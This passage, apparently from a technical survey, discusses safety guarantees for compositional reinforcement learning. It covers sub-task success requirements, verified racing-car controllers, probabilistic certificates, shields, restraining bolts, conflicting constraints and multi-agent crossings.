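Policy A has the higher satisfaction probability, but most owners would prefer policy B. If the penalty is 1 for a timeout and $c$ for a crash, the expected penalty is $0.1c$ for A and 0.11 for B. B is therefore better whenever a crash is more than 10 per cent worse than a timeout.

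Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, tested their method in a labyrinth with lava in some of the rooms. Their planning model has a single failure state that covers both touching the lava and running out of time. In the grid version, either one ended the run with no reward. In another version, a rolling ball lost reward at every step in proportion to its distance from the exit. Rolling into the lava would have ended those losses early, so they added a penalty of 1 for touching it. The penalty affects how each policy trains, but the planner still uses only the probability of success.

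*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) also counts a timeout as an error. A model racing car that needs more than 30 steps for a segment goes to the error state. A proof that the car never reaches that state rules out both crashes and timeouts, so grouping them does no harm there. The grouping matters when some failures remain and someone has to choose between policies, because the error state doesn't distinguish crashes from timeouts.

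One remedy is to put a separate limit on violations:

$$\max_\pi\ \Pr(\text{success}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr(\text{crash}) \le 0.01$$

This excludes policy A. Sub-tasks in a chain must share the limit, so with twenty of them, each may crash only about 0.05 per cent of the time.

Constrained MDPs similarly assign each violation a cost and limit the expected total. Chen and colleagues point out that this limit holds only on average. An expected 0.1 collisions per run could mean one collision in one of every ten runs, or ten collisions in one of every hundred. Training methods also do not guarantee that the finished policy stays within the limit.

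Another remedy is to rank the objectives, for example by first minimising the probability of a crash and then maximising the probability of success among the remaining policies. This selects B from the table. However, a strict ranking also places a robot that never leaves the start above one that nearly always finishes and crashes once in a million runs. A small tolerance for crashes solves this, but the designer then has to choose its size, as with a separate limit.

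### A required success rate for each sub-task

Neary and colleagues work backwards from the success rate required for the whole task. Each sub-task has sets of entry and exit states, a time limit and a required success probability $p_c$. They prove that if every policy succeeds with probability at least $p_c$ from each of its entry states, the whole system succeeds at least as often as the plan predicts. They use an optimisation program to search for the lowest values of $p_c$ that still give the desired overall rate. The system then trains the policies in the plan, measures their success rates, and revises the plan if a policy cannot meet its requirement.

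In the labyrinth, the overall task had to succeed 95 per cent of the time, and each action had a 10 per cent chance of going wrong. The first plan took the shortest route, through the lava rooms, which needed only four policies. The policy for one lava room had to succeed 97 per cent of the time but reached only 88 per cent after 500,000 training steps. The program then switched to a longer route without lava, made up of five sub-tasks that each had to succeed about 99 per cent of the time ($0.99^5 = 0.951$), and met the overall target.

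The whole process took fewer than two million steps, while a single policy for the entire labyrinth needed about thirty million. The split version had an advantage in this comparison because the designers had specified where each sub-task begins and ends.

The program abandoned the lava route because the success rate was too low. It would have done the same even if every failure in that room had been a harmless timeout.

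The theorem needs a lower bound that holds from every entry state, but the experiments estimated an average from 300 trial runs with random entry states. A policy that always fails from one entry state in ten and always succeeds from the rest averages 90 per cent, but its true lower bound is 0. The number of trials also limits the estimate, since even 300 successes out of 300 are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 1 per cent. A perfect score therefore only just supports the 99 per cent that each policy on the second route needed. The predicted overall success rates nevertheless closely matched the measured ones.

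Because the requirements belong to the sub-tasks, designers can reuse them. Neary and colleagues rearranged trained policies for new labyrinths, and in one case, before the system had taken any steps there, the program correctly predicted that it would meet its target.

### A proof for any track

Ivanov and colleagues used proofs instead of trial runs. They trained a model racing car to drive using only 21 laser distance readings, with separate neural networks for ordinary and sharp turns and another network to recognise the type of segment. A verification program then computed all the positions, headings and speeds that the car could reach from a segment's entry region, and checked that the car touched no wall and finished in the exit region.

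The exit region of every segment fits into the entry region of every other, so the proof covers any sequence of the five segments, including all of the nearly ten million possible ten-segment tracks. The guarantee also has no failure probability that could accumulate, so under its assumptions a track of twenty segments is as safe as a single segment.

This certainty requires a very small entry region. On a track 1.5 metres wide, the car had to enter each segment within a strip 8 centimetres wide, at 2.4 metres per second, and within about a quarter of a degree of straight ahead. Even so, the program had to divide the starting states for each turn into 1,000 pieces. Each piece took about 6 to 12 hours on average, depending on the turn. For all four turns, the total was about 36,500 hours of computing, or 19 days if all 80 processor cores stay busy. Ivanov and colleagues also had to change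 the rewards and retrain three or four times before a proof succeeded.

Other projects have applied the same idea to different systems. *Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives* (2022) combines previously trained controllers to perform LTL tasks that a robot can complete in finite time. Mandal (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, uses a sequence of certificates to prove that a simulated spacecraft reaches its goal and avoids unsafe behaviour.

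### Certificates for each edge of a SPECTRL graph

If random disturbances can push the robot off course, a proof can usually give only a probability. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* trains two neural networks for each edge of a SPECTRL graph, a policy and a certificate $V$. The certificate assigns every state a number that works like a risk score:

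- $V$ is never negative and is at most 1 in the starting region.
- $V$ is at least $\lambda$ in the unsafe region, where $\lambda$ is greater than 1.
- Until the robot reaches its target, the expected value of $V$ falls at every step.

The expected value of $V$ starts at no more than 1 and can only fall. If the robot had more than a $1/\lambda$ chance of entering the unsafe region, the expected value on arrival would be greater than 1, which is impossible. The probability of success is therefore at least $1 - 1/\lambda$. The paper improves this bound to

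$$1 - \frac{\gamma^N}{\lambda}$$

where $\gamma$ is the factor by which the expected value shrinks at each step (not the discount factor), and $N$ is the smallest number of steps in which the robot could reach the unsafe region. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the step size from the paper's experiment, $\lambda = 100$ now guarantees about 99.87 per cent instead of 99 per cent.

A verification program checks that the conditions on $V$ hold throughout the region. Each certificate covers the whole sub-goal region where its edge starts, so the handover is safe no matter where the previous policy arrives in that region.

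The experiment used nine rooms, with random noise in the robot's movements. The method found no certificate for a single policy that crossed the whole building. With the task split into edges, it certified a route with three sub-tasks. The bounds for individual edges in the building ranged from 57.7 to 75.1 per cent, and the bound for the complete route was only 33 per cent. At 75 per cent per edge, a chain of twenty would have a bound of 0.3 per cent. These are lower bounds, so the true success rate may be much higher, but a user who needs a guarantee for the three-part route can rely only on the 33 per cent. In the simulated runs shown in the paper, the three chained policies never hit a wall, although the single policy sometimes did.

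### Shields and restraining bolts

Safety can also come from a program that runs alongside the policies. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) builds such a program, called a shield, from a safety formula and a simplified model of the environment. The shield stops the learner from taking actions that could lead to a violation.

When the robot is $d$ metres from the wall in the corridor, it can stop in time only if its speed is at most $\sqrt{2d}$. A shield that enforces this rule would slow the robot down before it reached the door. The shield needs no information about the sub-tasks, so it protects every handover between them. But it does not guide the robot to its goal, and a shielded robot may still run out of time. In the paper's experiments, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones, and usually learned better. The main drawback is that someone has to supply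 the model.

Chen and colleagues' method, which switches between a direct and a cautious policy, looks only one step ahead. On their grids the robot has no momentum, so one step is enough if the cautious policy has a safe way to continue. In a nine-room test, the combined policy took 28 steps, compared with 30 for the cautious policy alone and 25 for the shortest safe route. In the corridor, one step of warning would come too late. The method also fails to learn the constraint when the region to reach and the region to avoid are connected.

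The model a shield relies on may be wrong. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) therefore give the shield a set of possible transition probabilities and require policies to satisfy an LTL formula with at least a chosen probability, even in the worst case. They prove that the shield allows exactly the policies that are safe in this sense.

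For example, suppose a robot has crossed a wet floor 300 times without slipping, and a new task involves 20 crossings. Each crossing could still carry a 1 per cent chance of a slip, which would give the task an 18 per cent chance of failure. If the limit for the task is 10 per cent, the shield would have to restrict the crossings. After 1,000 safe crossings, the highest plausible chance of a slip drops to 0.3 per cent per crossing, or about 6 per cent for the task, so the shield could allow them all. The robot has to make the first crossings without this protection, ideally in a realistic simulator.

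A restraining bolt changes an agent's rewards but leaves the choice of action to the agent. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2018) expresses the restrictions in LTLf or in LDLf, a more expressive logic for finite runs. A bolt must recognise violations but does not need a model that predicts them. However, the agent may break the rules while it learns, and it may continue to do so if the reward for breaking them exceeds the bolt's penalty.

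### Constraints that conflict

Two constraints may each be easy to satisfy and still be impossible to satisfy together. Suppose a quadcopter has to stay above 10 metres on the way to q and below 5 metres on the way from q to p, and it can descend at most 1 metre per step. It can fly either leg on its own. But SPECTRL's sequence operator cuts the run between two consecutive steps, and the quadcopter would have to drop more than 5 metres between them. Adding a leg without a constraint solves the problem:

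$$(\text{achieve } q \text{ ensuring } \mathit{high})\,;\ \text{achieve true}\,;\ (\text{achieve } p \text{ ensuring } \mathit{low})$$

A program that checked the original formula without the environment would find no contradiction, because the conflict depends on how fast the quadcopter can descend.

If nobody notices the conflict, every policy has a satisfaction probability of 0, so a policy that crashes immediately scores as well as any other. Neary and colleagues' program at least stops and reports that the problem is infeasible when the policies have used up their training budgets and no plan meets the target. The designer still has to find out whether the cause is a conflict or too little training.

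Separate shields can also conflict. Suppose one shield keeps a car away from the vehicle in front and another keeps it away from the vehicle behind. When both vehicles are close, the first shield may allow only braking and the second only holding speed, so no action satisfies both. A single shield for both rules would have kept the car out of that situation. Designers who add a rule therefore need to build one shield for all the rules, unless they can show that the existing shield and a separate shield for the new rule always have an allowed action in common.

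### What a guarantee covers

The guarantees depend on different assumptions about the environment:

| Method | What it guarantees | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Neary and colleagues | a minimum success rate for the whole task | each policy meets its required rate from every entry state |
| Ivanov and colleagues | no collision with a wall on any track made of the five segments | the equations for the car and its laser sensor are correct |
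| Certificates for SPECTRL | a minimum probability of satisfying the formula | the dynamics and the distribution of the noise are correct |
| Shielding (2017) | no violation of the safety formula | the model identifies the unsafe actions |
| Robust shielding | a minimum probability of satisfying the formula | the true transition probabilities lie in the given set |

The labels must also be correct. Neary and colleagues assume that some mechanism detects when a sub-task is finished, even when the agent sees only camera images. In the racing case of *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, the controller can safely drive any sequence of segments if its perception is perfect. Ivanov and colleagues' proof also covered their segment detector's mistakes, because they had equations that model the laser readings from every position. No comparable equations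 exist for most camera images.

Finally, a guarantee covers only what the formula includes. *Runtime Interchange for Adaptive Re-use of Intelligent Cyber-Physical System Controllers* (Pearce, Yang and Pinisetty, 2021) describes a verified racing car of the same type whose controller had learned only to avoid the walls. The guarantee does not cover a bystander who walks onto the track or a second car. If two such cars share a track, the one behind may crash into the one in front, even though both have a proof of safety.

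### Agents with separate specifications

Suppose two cars must each cross an intersection without a collision. Each car's policy was trained on an empty road, where it always satisfied its task formula. If both cars arrive at the same time and drive on, they collide and violate both formulas. Training with another car present helps only if that car behaves in training as it will on the road.

Now suppose that, because of a deadline, the first car to cross always succeeds but the car that waits succeeds only 80 per cent of the time. Either order is a Nash equilibrium, because neither car can raise its own satisfaction probability by changing only its own policy. But if each developer trains for the order that favours their own car, neither car will wait.

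Jothimurugan's (2023) doctoral thesis, also called *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, uses cars at a crossing as an example. The method combines the cars' abstract graphs into one, searches for joint plans and checks whether they are Nash equilibria. It also adds punishment strategies, in which the other agents make a deviation unprofitable. An equilibrium removes the incentive to deviate, but it does not protect a car from another with faulty software or a different specification. Developers who cannot agree on a joint plan could write the same right-of-way rule into both specifications. Each car's proof could then assume that the other car follows the rule, provided someone also proves that it does.
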